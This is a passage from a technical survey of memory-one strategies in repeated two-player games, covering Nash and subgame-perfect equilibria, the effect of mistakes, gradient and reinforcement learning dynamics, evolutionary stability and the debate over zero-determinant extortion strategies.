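In *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, Stewart and Plotkin (2014) look for every memory-one strategy that no rare newcomer can invade in a large population under strong selection, a requirement they note is the same as Nash equilibrium. Their list for symmetric two-action games has four classes: self-cooperators with p_CC = 1, self-defectors with p_DD = 0, self-alternators with p_CD = 0 and p_DC = 1, and equalizers. For the first three, they give the inequalities above without discounting and in strict form. Strict inequalities exclude equilibria on the boundary, such as win-stay lose-shift at T = 5.

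Stewart and Plotkin also reject any strategy that belongs to two of the classes, such as grim and tit-for-tat, which both have p_CC = 1 and p_DD = 0. Akin accepts both because Akin's players start by cooperating and never stop. When the long-run outcome would depend on the opening, Stewart and Plotkin instead assume a small rate of mistakes and let it go to zero. Two tit-for-tat players then earn 2.25 instead of 3, and a player who always cooperates does better against tit-for-tat than another tit-for-tat player does.

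LaPorte and colleagues add a missing class, in which the players alternate between CC and DD. Stewart and Plotkin had dismissed this case, where p_CC = 0 and p_DD = 1. They argued that some small change to the strategy would always be profitable, because if a change in one direction lowers the payoff, the opposite change raises it. But probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1, so the opposite change may not be available. In the stag hunt above, (0, 0.5, 0.5, 1) is a counterexample. Two players who use it reach the alternation from any start and average 3, while always cooperating against it earns 1.67 and always defecting earns 2.33.

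The correction matters for stag hunts and similar games but not for the prisoner's dilemma. McAvoy and colleagues repeat the list of four classes when they discuss the donation game, but the omission causes no error there because the donation game is a prisoner's dilemma.

### Players who differ

The conditions on a cooperative strategy restrict only what the co-player can gain against it. Two players can therefore use two different cooperative strategies, such as tit-for-tat and grim, and still be in equilibrium. The same is true of two defecting or two alternating strategies, provided that their opening moves are compatible.

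Players may also value the outcomes differently. Akin (2015), in *What You Gotta Know to Play Good in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, argues that if payoffs measure each player's own preferences, there is no common scale on which to compare them and no reason to assume that the game is symmetric. Let the co-player's payoffs be T′, R′, P′ and S′. Without discounting, a player with p_CC = 1 is then in a cooperative equilibrium if the co-player's strategy meets the corresponding test and

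p_DD(T′ − R′) ≤ (1 − p_CD)(R′ − P′)

p_DC(T′ − R′) ≤ (1 − p_CD)(R′ − S′).

The player's own payoffs don't appear in these conditions. If the co-player's temptation is 5.5 instead of 5 and all other payoffs are as usual, the player can forgive only one defection in six instead of one in three, and win-stay lose-shift no longer meets the conditions. A player who doesn't know the co-player's payoffs can still use grim or tit-for-tat, because both meet the conditions in any prisoner's dilemma with 2R′ > T′ + S′.

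Even in the symmetric game, two different equalizers can be in equilibrium with unequal payoffs, such as 3 and 2. These papers do not classify other pairs with different response probabilities. One can still test any pair by checking the 32 deterministic deviators for each player.

### Equilibria outside the lists

LaPorte and colleagues leave out pairs that reach a regular pattern only after some other opening. For example, if two win-stay lose-shift players open with defection in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, they defect once and cooperate from then on. This is an equilibrium when δ ≥ 1/2, as it is when they open with cooperation, but at δ = 0.9 each player earns 1.8 instead of 2.

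The restriction to regular openings also explains why the discounted alternators need different first moves. Two players who follow the same strategy, including its opening, can start alternating only by chance. With (0.4, 0, 1, 0.4), for example, they randomise until their moves differ and then alternate forever. Under long-run averages, the random phase does not affect the players' payoffs, and the strategy is a symmetric Nash equilibrium.

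Equilibria in which players never stop randomising are also outside the five patterns. LaPorte and colleagues set them aside as fragile, because a player is willing to randomise only when both moves are equally good, and a small change in the payoffs can make one move better. They treat equalizers separately. The donation game has equilibria of this kind that are not equalizers, although Stewart and Plotkin conclude that equalizers are the only ones.

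Take b = 3 and c = 1 again, and let both players use (y, 0, 0, y). This is a less reliable form of win-stay lose-shift: after a round in which both made the same move, each cooperates with probability y, and after a round in which their moves differed, both defect. A deviator therefore faces only two situations. When the last moves differed, the co-player is certain to defect. Cooperating would cost 1 and prolong the situation, so the deviator should defect. When the last moves matched, there are two options:

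- Cooperating earns 3y − 1 on average. With probability 1 − y the moves then differ, which adds a round that earns nothing, so the average is (3y − 1)/(2 − y) per round.
- Defecting earns 3y on average. With probability y the moves then differ, so the average is 3y/(1 + y) per round.

The two averages are equal when 6y² − 4y − 1 = 0, which gives y ≈ 0.860. Both are then about 1.387, and no deviator can do better. Two players who use (0.860, 0, 0, 0.860) also earn about 1.387 each, so the strategy is a symmetric Nash equilibrium, and all four outcomes keep recurring when they play each other. The strategy is not an equalizer, because a player who always cooperates against it earns −1 per round in the long run.

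Stewart and Plotkin's proof treats a small change in strategy as neutral only if two effects of the change are both zero. Here the effects are not zero but cancel exactly, so the list of four is incomplete even for the prisoner's dilemma. At the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the corresponding equation is 7y² − 6y − 1 = 0, whose only solution between 0 and 1 is y = 1, which is win-stay lose-shift itself.

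## Mistakes and threats that are never carried out

Two tit-for-tat players who open with cooperation are in a Nash equilibrium when δ is at least 2/3, because each expects the other to answer a defection with a defection. Suppose δ = 0.9 and one of them defects by accident. If both keep to tit-for-tat, they will take turns defecting forever. The player who punishes the accident gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, a discounted payoff of 5/(1 + δ), or about 2.63. Forgiving it would restore mutual cooperation at once and give that player 3, so neither player would want to carry out the threat that keeps them both cooperating.

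The definition of Nash equilibrium allows such threats because it compares only what whole strategies earn from the first round on. It takes into account whether a player's response makes a defection unprofitable, but not whether the response is good for the player who makes it, since the threat is never carried out in equilibrium. Some responses don't even affect a deviator. For example, two players who use (1, 1, 0, 0) and open with defection are in equilibrium because each will defect forever whatever the other does. Their p_CC and p_CD could have any values, since these apply only after a player has cooperated. But if both cooperated once by accident, each would then cooperate forever, even against a co-player who had started to defect.

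### Subgame perfection

A pair of strategies is a *subgame-perfect equilibrium* if the strategies are in Nash equilibrium from every possible history onwards, including histories that the players would never produce. Reinhard Selten introduced the concept in 1965. A standard result shows that it is enough to check that neither player can gain, after any history, by departing from their strategy once and then returning to it. Jones and Zhang (2004) point out in *Rationality and bounded information in repeated games* that if both players react only to the last outcome, this check is needed in only four situations, one for each outcome. It is then the sign test applied to discounted payoffs, which requires that the continuation advantage after each outcome have the sign that the prescribed response requires.

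For tit-for-tat with the usual payoffs, the four checks are:

- After CC the player should cooperate, which requires δ ≥ 2/3.
- After CD the player should defect, which requires δ ≤ 2/3.
- After DC the player should cooperate, which requires δ ≥ 1/4.
- After DD the player should defect, which requires δ ≤ 1/4.

In general, no δ satisfies all four conditions, because the two thresholds, (T − R)/(R − S) and (P − S)/(T − P), are equal only in additive games. In the donation game both equal c/b, and at exactly that discount factor tit-for-tat is an equalizer, so every response to it earns the same payoff.

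By the same reasoning, most reactive equilibria of the donation game are not subgame perfect. Against a reactive co-player, the continuation advantage has the same sign after all four outcomes, so a player should always cooperate, always defect, or be indifferent after every outcome. The only subgame perfect reactive strategies are therefore always defect and the equalizers. Partner strategies with less than the maximum forgiveness are excluded because a player using one would do better to forgive more.

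### One game after every outcome

Jones and Zhang look for subgame-perfect equilibria by turning the repeated game into a single round. Let V(o) be a player's expected discounted total after outcome o if both players keep to their strategies, and define

U(o) = payoff from o + δV(o).

The value of reaching CC in the next round doesn't depend on what happened in the last one. After every outcome, the players therefore face the same 2 × 2 game, with payoffs U instead of T, R, P and S. Their response probabilities after each outcome must form a Nash equilibrium of this game.

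U depends on the strategies, which must in turn be consistent with U. Jones and Zhang get around this by guessing. If both players use the same strategy, the equilibria of the U-game depend only on how U(CC) compares with U(DC) and how U(CD) compares with U(DD), which gives nine cases. When the best reply to either move is to match it, the U-game has three equilibria: both players cooperate, both defect, or both cooperate with some probability p. The responses to CD and DC must then be equal, so there are 3³ = 27 candidate strategies. Inequalities between the values eliminate 15 of these, and solving for U in the other 12 leaves nine.

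The equilibria considered here fall into two classes: pairs of deterministic strategies, and pairs in which both players use the same strategy. The deterministic class has six members. Always defect qualifies at every δ, and grim and win-stay lose-shift qualify from the same δ thresholds as for cooperative Nash equilibria. The other three are equilibria only when δ = (P − S)/(T − P). They are tit-for-tat against itself (in additive games only), (0, 0, 1, 0) against itself, and (0, 0, 1, 0) against tit-for-tat.

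The symmetric class has thirteen forms, ten of which involve randomising. In one of these, (1, p, p, p), players always cooperate after mutual cooperation and cooperate with probability p after any other outcome. In the donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, p can be about 0.606. After a breakdown, each player cooperates with this probability until both do so in the same round. Until then, cooperating and defecting both give a total of 18.17, so each player is willing to randomise. With these payoffs, the equilibrium exists when δ is at least 3/4.

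Another form is (p, 0, 0, p), the unreliable version of win-stay lose-shift. For b = 3 and c = 1, Jones and Zhang's formula gives p ≈ 0.860 as δ approaches 1, the same value that the direct calculation for long-run averages gives. Their 2004 list thus included a kind of equilibrium that Stewart and Plotkin's 2014 list omits. Jones and Zhang did not search for pairs in which the players randomise and use different strategies.

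### When mistakes bring about every outcome

Subgame perfection evaluates responses to outcomes that never occur. Another approach is to make them occur. Suppose each player makes the opposite of the intended move with a small probability ε, and payoffs are long-run averages. A player who intends to cooperate with probability p_o after outcome o then actually cooperates with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)p_o, and

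slope for p_o = (1 − 2ε) × v_o × A(o).

With mistakes, all four outcomes have positive frequency v_o, so passing the slope test, being a Nash equilibrium and passing the sign test become equivalent. The strategy (1, 0.5, 0, 0.4) is a Nash equilibrium without mistakes but not with rare ones, because a player would gain by always defecting after CD.

But the gain may be very small, because v_o is small. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, when players err in 1% of moves, two players who use (1, 1/3) earn 1.942 each, and one who switches to always cooperating earns 1.960. Two tit-for-tat players earn 1 each, and one who switches to always cooperating earns 1.95. Neither strategy is an equilibrium, but only the tit-for-tat players gain much by switching.

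Tit-for-tat does so badly because a single mistake affects play until the next one. With the usual payoffs, two tit-for-tat players average 2.25 per round. They each earn 0.75 more per round while both cooperate, which lasts about 1/(2ε) rounds, until either player errs. Tit-for-tat prescribes defection after CD, but cooperating there would restore mutual cooperation and raise the player's total payoff by roughly 0.375/ε, which grows without limit as mistakes become rarer.

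Two players who use win-stay lose-shift return to cooperation two rounds after a mistake, so the strategy survives rare mistakes if 2R > T + P. In the donation game this means b > 2c.

Grim survives for a different reason. Two grim players who make mistakes defect in almost every round, because they resume cooperation only if both err at once. A player who cooperates during mutual defection loses P − S. With probability ε the co-player cooperates by mistake in the same round, and mutual cooperation then lasts about 1/(2ε) rounds, each worth R − P more than defection. The expected gain is (R − P)/2, however small ε is. Grim is thus an equilibrium if this is less than P − S, or

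R + 2S < 3P.

In the donation game with mistakes, grim is a Nash equilibrium if b < 3c. If b is larger, the best reply to grim is to always cooperate. Grim can sustain cooperation when players make no mistakes, but when they do, the equilibrium is mutual defection.

The order of the limits matters. If δ is below 1 and mistakes are so rare that the game usually ends before the first one, the conditions are those for subgame perfection, and grim players who open with cooperation usually keep cooperating.

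| Strategy | Discounting, with mistakes far rarer than endings | Long-run averages, with rare mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | every δ | all payoffs |
| Grim | δ > (T − R)/(T − P) | R + 2S < 3P |
| Win-stay lose-shift | δ > (T − R)/(R − P) | 2R > T + P |
| Tit-for-tat | no range of δ | never |

Lorberbaum, Bohning and colleagues (2002), in *Are there really no evolutionarily stable strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma?*, show that the same three memory-one strategies are the only evolutionarily stable ones when every response probability must lie between a small e and 1 − e. A population using an evolutionarily stable strategy resists any rare alternative. Clemens (2013), in *n-Move Memory Evolutionarily Stable Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a student draft, adds the payoff conditions for long-run averages. David Housman questions Lorberbaum's proof in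 his comments on the draft, but the conditions don't depend on that proof. Kim, Choi and Baek (2021), in *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculate the best reply to each of the sixteen deterministic strategies in the donation game and find the same three strategies, with the same thresholds.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, both conditions in the right-hand column are exact ties, and mistakes break the ties. At an error rate of 1%, two players who use win-stay lose-shift earn 2.951 each, but a player who switches to always defecting earns 2.985. Two grim players earn 1.040 each, and a player who switches to always cooperating earns 1.020. So grim is an equilibrium at these payoffs, but win-stay lose-shift is not.

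A longer punishment would fix this. Clemens describes a version of win-stay lose-shift with an n-round memory, in which players defect for n rounds after a mistake and then cooperate again. It is stable if (n + 1)R > T + nP. With the usual payoffs, two rounds of punishment are enough, because a defector gets 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 over three rounds instead of the 9 from cooperating.

### All sixteen deterministic strategies

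In *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Usui and Ueda (2021) find the three strategies using the Bellman equation, which defines the best obtainable payoff in terms of the best one obtainable a round later. They consider two players who take turns learning a best response to each other's current strategy, and look for deterministic strategies at which this process can stop with both players using the same one.

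The eight unknowns are the values of cooperating and of defecting after each of the four outcomes. Each of the sixteen strategies corresponds to a guess about which of the two values is larger after each outcome. Usui and Ueda solve the equations under each guess and check whether the solution agrees with it. For always cooperate, cooperating would be worth R/(1 − δ) and defecting would be worth T + δR/(1 − δ). Defecting would be worth more because T > R, which contradicts the guess. Only always defect, grim and win-stay lose-shift pass this check for a whole range of δ.

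Their numerical example has T = 6, R = 4, P = 1 and S = 0, with δ = 0.9. The table gives the continuation advantages, with the prescribed move in brackets. An asterisk marks an advantage with the wrong sign for the prescribed move.

| Last outcome | Always defect | Grim | Win-stay lose-shift | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | −1 (D) | 25 (C) | 0.7 (C) | 8.4 (C) |
| CD | −1 (D) | −1 (D) | −3.7 (D) | 8.4 (D)* |
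| DC | −1 (D) | −1 (D) | −3.7 (D) | 18.4 (C) |
| DD | −1 (D) | −1 (D) | 0.7 (C) | 18.4 (D)* |

Usui and Ueda also simulated a learner facing a grim player. At δ = 0.2, below grim's threshold of 2/5 in this game, the best reply is to always defect, but the learner settled on grim. The grim player never cooperated again after the learner's first defection, so the learner could try defecting against a cooperator only once. When the grim player made a mistake in 1% of moves, the learner learned to always defect.

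Usui and Ueda expected their equilibrium to be weaker than subgame perfection, which applies to every history rather than only four outcomes. By Jones and Zhang's argument, the two are equivalent for players who remember one round. Ueda (2021) notes in *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* that only a suitable opening needs to be added, and proves that these equilibria remain equilibria when players can learn strategies with longer memories.

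Meylahn and Janssen (2022), in *Limiting Dynamics for Q-Learning with Memory One*, used computer algebra to find all equilibrium pairs of deterministic memory-one strategies, and the conditions for each, in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and hawk-dove (another name for the Snowdrift game). Only win-stay lose-shift against itself can be an equilibrium in all three. The sign test shows why. It requires

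T − R ≤ δ(R − P) and S − P ≤ δ(R − P).

In the prisoner's dilemma, S is below P, so only the condition on T matters. In the stag hunt, R exceeds T and P exceeds S, so both conditions hold at every δ. In the Snowdrift game, both conditions can restrict δ. For example, with T = 1.2, R = 1, S = 0.5 and P = 0, they require δ ≥ 0.2 and δ ≥ 0.5. Grim and always defect fail in the Snowdrift game because the best reply to permanent defection is to cooperate. *Average-reward reinforcement learning in two-player two-action games* (Van Duijl, 2024) found very similar results for the three games with average payoffs.

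### Learning a strategy by watching it

All these conditions assume that each player knows the other's strategy, including the responses that only a mistake would reveal. Kim and colleagues drop this assumption. In their model an observer watches M pairs of players who all use the same deterministic memory-one strategy, infers what it might be, and chooses a best response. They set b = 1, so c is the cost of cooperation as a share of the benefit.

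If M is much larger than 1/ε, the observer sees enough mistakes to work out the best response. If M is large but much smaller than 1/ε, the observer learns only how the strategy reacts to common outcomes. This is still enough to find the best response to ten of the sixteen strategies. The observer can fully identify eight of them and cannot tell the other two, (0, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 1), apart, but the best response to both is to always defect.

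The other six strategies fall into two groups that the observer can't tell apart:

- If everyone defects, the strategy could be always defect, grim or (0, 1, 1, 0).
- If everyone cooperates, it could be always cooperate, win-stay lose-shift or (1, 1, 1, 0).

Kim and colleagues assume that the observer considers the three candidates equally likely. An observer who has seen only defection then chooses win-stay lose-shift if c is below 16/33, and grim otherwise. An observer who has seen only cooperation chooses win-stay lose-shift if c is below 2/9, and (0, 0, 0, 1) otherwise.

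A strategy is a *self-confirming equilibrium* if it is a best response to the player's beliefs and nothing the player observes contradicts those beliefs. Win-stay lose-shift passes Kim and colleagues' test for this when the cost c is below 2/9. It is then also a true best response to itself, which requires only c < 1/2. Always defect is a Nash equilibrium at every cost but fails the test, so uncertainty could lead a population out of mutual defection.

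That escape depends heavily on the equal weights. Win-stay lose-shift appeals to an observer who sees only defection mostly because it exploits (0, 1, 1, 0) for a payoff of 1 per round. It earns −c/2 against always defect and (1 − 3c)/5 against grim. If the observer ruled out (0, 1, 1, 0) and considered the other two equally likely, win-stay lose-shift would be the best choice only for c between 4/27 and 2/11, or about 0.15 to 0.18. At lower costs the observer would always cooperate, and at higher costs would defect. Always defect also qualifies under the usual definition of a self-confirming equilibrium, which accepts any belief that fits the observations, because a player who believes that the others would defect after every outcome will never see evidence against this unless someone makes a mistake.

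## Whether learning and evolution reach these equilibria

Players in a Nash equilibrium have no reason to leave it, but whether players who start elsewhere ever reach one depends on how they revise their strategies. Each player might adjust their response probabilities in small steps, raising those for which their own payoff has a positive slope and lowering those for which the slope is negative. Alternatively, players in a population might copy others who earn more, with someone occasionally trying a random new strategy.

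A player who follows slopes stops at any strategy that passes the slope test, including some that are not best responses. A player who imitates others can switch to a distant strategy in one move if somebody else already uses it. Imitation never stops while random new strategies keep appearing, so researchers measure how much time a population spends near each equilibrium.

### One learner and a fixed co-player

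*Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games* examines a player who adjusts its strategy by following the gradient of its own payoff while the co-player's memory-one strategy stays fixed. Unless the co-player uses an equalizer or the repeating strategy (1, 1, 0, 0), at least one of the learner's cooperation probabilities always ends at 0 or 1. Against a randomly drawn co-player, the learner's final strategy is almost certain to be deterministic or equivalent to always cooperating or always defecting.

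Chen and Zinger studied a learner whose co-player uses a zero-determinant strategy under which the two payoffs rise and fall together, as they do under extortion, generosity and tit-for-tat. They proved that if 2P < T + S < 2R, none of the learner's slopes is ever negative, and every path along which the learner's payoff keeps rising leads to full cooperation.

In other cases learners often get stuck. The table shows three examples from the same study, each with 100,000 random starting strategies.

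| T, R, P, S | Fixed co-player | Payoffs at which the learner stops | Runs that stop at the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 2, 0, −1 | (1, 0.12, 0.88, 0) | 2, 2.67 or 2.79 | under 16% |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | (0.997, 0.005, 0.018, 0.015) | 1.06 or 2.57 | about 61% |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | (0.860, 0, 0.225, 0.252) | 1.81, 1.85 or 1.87 | about 44% |

In the last example, the learner loses at most 0.06 per round by stopping in the wrong place. But the co-player earns 0.80 if the learner settles on always defecting and 3.77 if the learner settles on always cooperating. A player who chooses a strategy to steer a selfish learner may therefore have little control over the result. Such traps occurred against only a minority of the 1,000 random co-players tested with the usual payoffs.

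Mistakes eventually let the learner escape the traps. When the learner sometimes made the opposite of the intended move, every run in three games reached the best available payoff, to two decimal places. Mistakes make every outcome occur some of the time, so slopes that were zero become nonzero. If mistakes are rare, however, these slopes are small, and a learner may stay near a poor strategy for a long time before escaping.

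### When both players learn

If both players learn, each one's changes alter the other's slopes. The reactive strategies of the donation game show how much the starting point can matter. Suppose two players use the same strategy and take equally small steps. Their slopes for p_C and p_D are then in the ratio of x to 1 − x, where x is their rate of cooperation. Since x = p_D/(1 − r) and 1 − x = (1 − p_C)/(1 − r), this is the ratio of p_D to 1 − p_C. It follows that

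(1 − p_C)² + p_D²

stays constant as they learn. In the square of reactive strategies, the players move along a circle centred on tit-for-tat. Both probabilities rise if r is above c/b and fall if it is below.

With b = 3 and c = 1, three pairs of players that differ only in their initial forgiveness reach three different kinds of equilibrium.

| Start | End | Kind of equilibrium | Each player's payoff, before and after |
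|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.3) | (1, 0.316) | cooperative | 1.50, 2 |
| (0.9, 0.6) | (0.395, 0.061) | equalizer | 1.71, 0.18 |
| (0.9, 0.8) | (0.194, 0) | defecting | 1.78, 0 |

The pair with the highest initial payoff ends up with the lowest. Each player gains by cooperating less against a co-player who forgives 80% of defections, but both lose when they both do this.

The first pair stops at (1, 0.316) because neither player defects any more, so the slope for p_D is zero. If rare mistakes keep producing defections, the players continue raising p_D until r falls to c/b, which is generous tit-for-tat. But Wolfe and Plotkin prove that if identical learners with moderate step sizes move slightly past this point, so that r is below c/b, both probabilities keep falling and the players never return.

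### Populations of fast and slow learners

In October 2026, Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 players who each adjust their strategy by following the slope of their average payoff against the whole population. Cooperation has a benefit of 1 and a cost of 1/2, so cooperating raises a player's payoff against co-players whose reciprocity r exceeds 1/2. The players start with random reactive strategies, and every response probability stays between 0.001 and 0.999. The learning rate, which sets the size of a player's steps, is 0.2 for everyone in one version and ranges evenly from 0.01 to 0.39 across players in the other.

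The population ends up playing always defect when learning rates are equal, but approaches generous tit-for-tat when they are varied. Payoffs under generous tit-for-tat are almost as high as under full cooperation.

In both populations, the average reciprocity of random strategies is zero and all slopes are negative at first, so everyone becomes less cooperative. Fast learners soon stop forgiving defections, and most of them also lose much of their p_C. Slow learners have barely changed by then, and when they do become less cooperative, their co-players mostly defect. Because p_C applies only after a co-player has cooperated, it now has little effect on slow learners' payoff, and they hardly change it. In a population that always defects, p_D falls 999 times as fast as p_C. Slow learners who started with a high p_C therefore end up close to tit-for-tat, and they make it worthwhile for others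 to cooperate again.

Wolfe and Plotkin checked this explanation by changing the learning rates once all players had stopped forgiving. By then the distribution of p_C had already determined the outcome, so the varied population still reached generous tit-for-tat after they gave everyone the same low rate, and the uniform population still ended at always defect after they gave it varied rates.

They also prove a sufficient condition for recovery. If p_D stays at its minimum and the population average of

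(br − c)(1 + r)

is positive, then every player gains by raising p_C, and all of them reach tit-for-tat. At these payoffs a tit-for-tat player contributes about 1 to the average and a player who always defects about −1/2, so a mixture of the two recovers if more than a third play tit-for-tat. The varied population in the simulation began to recover even before it met this condition.

Varied learning rates also help a population recover from a disturbance. Wolfe and Plotkin ran 500 simulations with varied rates and 500 with equal rates, each time moving a random share of 250 players slightly away from generous tit-for-tat. Every player's p_C returned to its maximum in all the runs with varied rates, but no player's did in any run with equal rates. Adding small random changes to each step also brought a population with equal rates close to generous tit-for-tat. These changes did not help pairs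 who played only each other. After 1,240 steps, 98.9% of 1,000 such pairs were cooperating in fewer than 5% of rounds.

These results concern reactive players in the donation game who know their slopes exactly. Cooperation was also harder to reach when the benefit was small relative to the cost. The outcome varied from run to run in populations of ten, but in populations of 1,000 it was nearly predictable from the payoffs and the spread of learning rates.

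### Learning that also values the co-player's payoff

McAvoy and colleagues find that pairs of selfish learners do almost as badly with the full set of memory-one strategies. These learners repeatedly try small random changes to their strategy and keep those that raise their own payoff. With b = 2 and c = 1, the same ratio as in the population study, only about 6% of 100,000 pairs settled on mutual cooperation, while most settled on mutual defection.

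The result changes if one of the two players uses a rule that McAvoy and colleagues call *fairness-mediated team learning*. When the two payoffs are about equal, this player usually accepts changes that raise their sum, and when they are far apart, it usually accepts changes that reduce the difference. Most pairs with one such player end up cooperating, even though the other player is still selfish.

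If both players start by always defecting, their payoffs are equal, so the team learner tries to raise the total and begins to cooperate occasionally. This lowers its own payoff at first. But by cooperating in response to the co-player's moves, the team learner can make the co-player's slopes positive, and the selfish co-player then starts to cooperate for their own benefit. In the simulations, two selfish learners never escaped mutual defection. The team learner needs to care about both the total and fairness. A player who cared only about the total tended to cooperate unconditionally and let the co-player exploit them, while a player who cared only about fairness often reached payoffs that were equal but low.

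The team learner's rule can also spread because it gives its users higher payoffs. McAvoy and colleagues had it compete with selfish learning in a population where a rule becomes more common if its users earn more after a given number of learning steps. With fewer than about 20 steps, selfish learning takes over. With more than about 60, team learning does, even if only one player in a thousand uses it at the start. Between those numbers, the outcome depends on how common each rule is at the start.

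They also reanalyse data on people who unknowingly played against a strongly generous or a strongly extortionate computer program. People cooperated about 31% of the time in the first three rounds. In the last three, they cooperated 85% of the time with the generous program but 33% with the extortionate one. A purely selfish learner would have learned to cooperate with both, because cooperating paid best.

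### Nash equilibrium and evolutionary stability

When players imitate each other, ties become important. Suppose nearly everyone in a large population uses p and a few newcomers use σ. Almost all matches are against p, so newcomers spread if π(σ, p) is greater than π(p, p). A Nash equilibrium rules this out but allows the two to be equal, in which case the rare matches against newcomers decide. The strategy p is *evolutionarily stable* if, for every other strategy σ,

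π(p, p) > π(σ, p), or π(p, p) = π(σ, p) and π(p, σ) > π(σ, σ).

Tit-for-tat players who open with cooperation are in a Nash equilibrium but fail this test. In any mix of tit-for-tat players and players who always cooperate, everyone earns 3, so neither strategy has an advantage and the share of unconditional cooperators can drift up or down by chance. If that share reaches a, a newcomer who always defects averages 5a + 1(1 − a). This exceeds 3 once a is above 1/2, so defectors can then invade.

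In the imitation models that Wolfe and Plotkin review, populations cycle repeatedly. More generous players replace tit-for-tat players, and unconditional cooperators then replace the generous players. Defectors exploit the unconditional cooperators until defection is common and the cycle restarts.

The same problem affects any equilibrium in which some outcome never occurs, because a newcomer who would respond differently to that outcome earns the same as everyone else. For example, tit-for-tat players who open with defection do as well against always defect, and against each other, as always defect players do. Mistakes break many of these ties, so always defect, grim and win-stay lose-shift can each be evolutionarily stable at suitable payoffs. Murase and Baek note more generally that a population tends to settle on a unique equilibrium where every deviation is strictly worse, but is hard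 to keep near one where some deviations do equally well.

### Which equilibria imitation favours

Lesigang and colleagues simulate imitation among 100 players in their donation game with a third action, moderation. New strategies are so rare that everyone normally uses the same one. A newcomer then arrives with a random reactive strategy, which either takes over the population or dies out. Let d_j be the newcomers' average payoff minus the residents' when there are j newcomers. The probability that the new strategy takes over is

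1 / (1 + e^(−βd₁) + e^(−β(d₁ + d₂)) + …),

where β measures how strongly payoffs influence imitation. If all the differences are zero, this probability is about 1 in 100.

They ran the process for 100 million newcomers at each setting, with β = 1. They varied the benefit of cooperation from 2.2 to 4 and kept the other costs and benefits the same as before. A random strategy almost never satisfies an exact equality, so they counted strategies that came close to the equilibrium conditions. Equilibria in which everyone moderates were the most common when the benefit of full cooperation was low. As it rose, equilibria in which everyone cooperates replaced them. All other classes were rare.

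This is partly because random newcomers land near some classes of equilibrium more often than others. Classes that use two actions have fewer free parameters than the others, so random strategies land near them less often. Some classes also have stricter conditions. With a benefit of 3.5, cooperative and moderate equilibria resisted newcomers about equally well, but random strategies were more likely to satisfy the cooperative conditions.

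The two-action donation game shows a similar asymmetry. If p_C = 1, a random p_D satisfies the condition for a cooperative equilibrium with probability 1 − c/b. If p_D = 0, a random p_C satisfies the condition for a defecting equilibrium with probability c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, these probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3.

Equalizers are rare, even though they have as many free parameters as the one-action classes, because they are less resistant to newcomers. Lesigang and colleagues tested 100 equilibria of each class, each against 100,000 random newcomers, and newcomers displaced equalizers most often. For example, in the two-action game with b = 3 and c = 1, everyone in a population that uses the equalizer (2/3, 1/3) earns 1, and so does a newcomer with the partner strategy (1, 1/3). But two newcomers each earn 2 when they play each other, while an equalizer earns only 1.57 against a newcomer,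 so once there are a few newcomers, they have the higher average payoff.

In another imitation model, LaPorte and colleagues study what happens when one player sometimes sees the other's move before choosing. Fifty players start with strategies close to always defect and update them 100 million times in total, with b = 5, c = 1 and δ = 0.99. They use a memory-one strategy when they lead or when both move at once, and a separate rule when they follow. Cooperation was highest when all rounds were simultaneous and fell as more rounds had a leader. Followers usually learned to copy the leader's move when few rounds had a leader, but tended to defect whatever the leader did when most rounds had one.

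Cooperative equilibria exist with and without leaders, so the equilibrium conditions would not have predicted this decline. But the simulation covers only one set of parameters. Players try a random strategy in a tenth of all updates, which keeps the population mixed, whereas populations in Lesigang and colleagues' model are nearly uniform. Payoffs also affect imitation more strongly. At β = 10, a player copies someone who earns 0.1 more with probability 73%, compared with 52% if β were 1.

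### The dispute over zero-determinant strategies

Press and Dyson's title claims that some strategies "dominate any evolutionary opponent". Their evolutionary opponent is a single player who gradually adjusts their strategy in the direction that raises their own payoff, against an extortioner whose strategy is fixed. Press and Dyson conjectured from simulations that such a player can always reach full cooperation, and Chen and Zinger proved this for the usual payoffs.

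Evolution in a population is different because extortioners also meet each other. In *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, Adami and Hintze (2012) argue that equalizers and extortioners are both evolutionarily unstable, and that they lose to fairly common strategies and evolve into less coercive ones.

Extortioners do poorly against each other. Two extortioners with factor 3 earn 1 each per round, while a player who always cooperates earns 1.91 against an extortioner and 3 against another cooperator. A few extortioners can invade a population of unconditional cooperators, since they earn 3.73 against cooperators, who earn 3 with each other, but their advantage disappears once they make up 4/9 of the population. Tit-for-tat players can displace extortioners altogether, because both strategies earn 1 when they meet, but tit-for-tat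 players earn 3 with each other.

Adami and Hintze find an exception. If extortioners can recognise one another, their strategy can be evolutionarily stable and still exploit others. But such players respond to who the co-player is as well as the last outcome, so their strategies are no longer memory-one.

Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, conclude that extortion cannot be an outcome of evolution but can help cooperation emerge. In a population that always defects, an extortioner earns 1 like everyone else, so extortion can spread by drift. An unconditional cooperator earns 0 against defectors but 1.91 against extortioners, so cooperation can begin to spread among extortioners but not among defectors. They also suggest that a host species could use extortion against the organisms living inside it. The two players would then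 come from separate populations, so extortioners need not meet each other.

Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, find that in all but the smallest populations, generous zero-determinant strategies resist replacement by any other strategy and can replace any non-cooperative zero-determinant strategy.

Population size affects whether a player can get ahead by abandoning a generous strategy. Suppose N players use a generous strategy with factor χ, and one switches to a strategy that earns L less than R against it. Each remaining player loses χL in the match against the player who switched, but this is only one of their N − 1 matches, so their average falls by χL/(N − 1). The player who switched loses L on average, and so is ahead only if χ is greater than N − 1. With χ = 2, that requires a population of two, where lowering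 the other player's payoff is as good as raising one's own.

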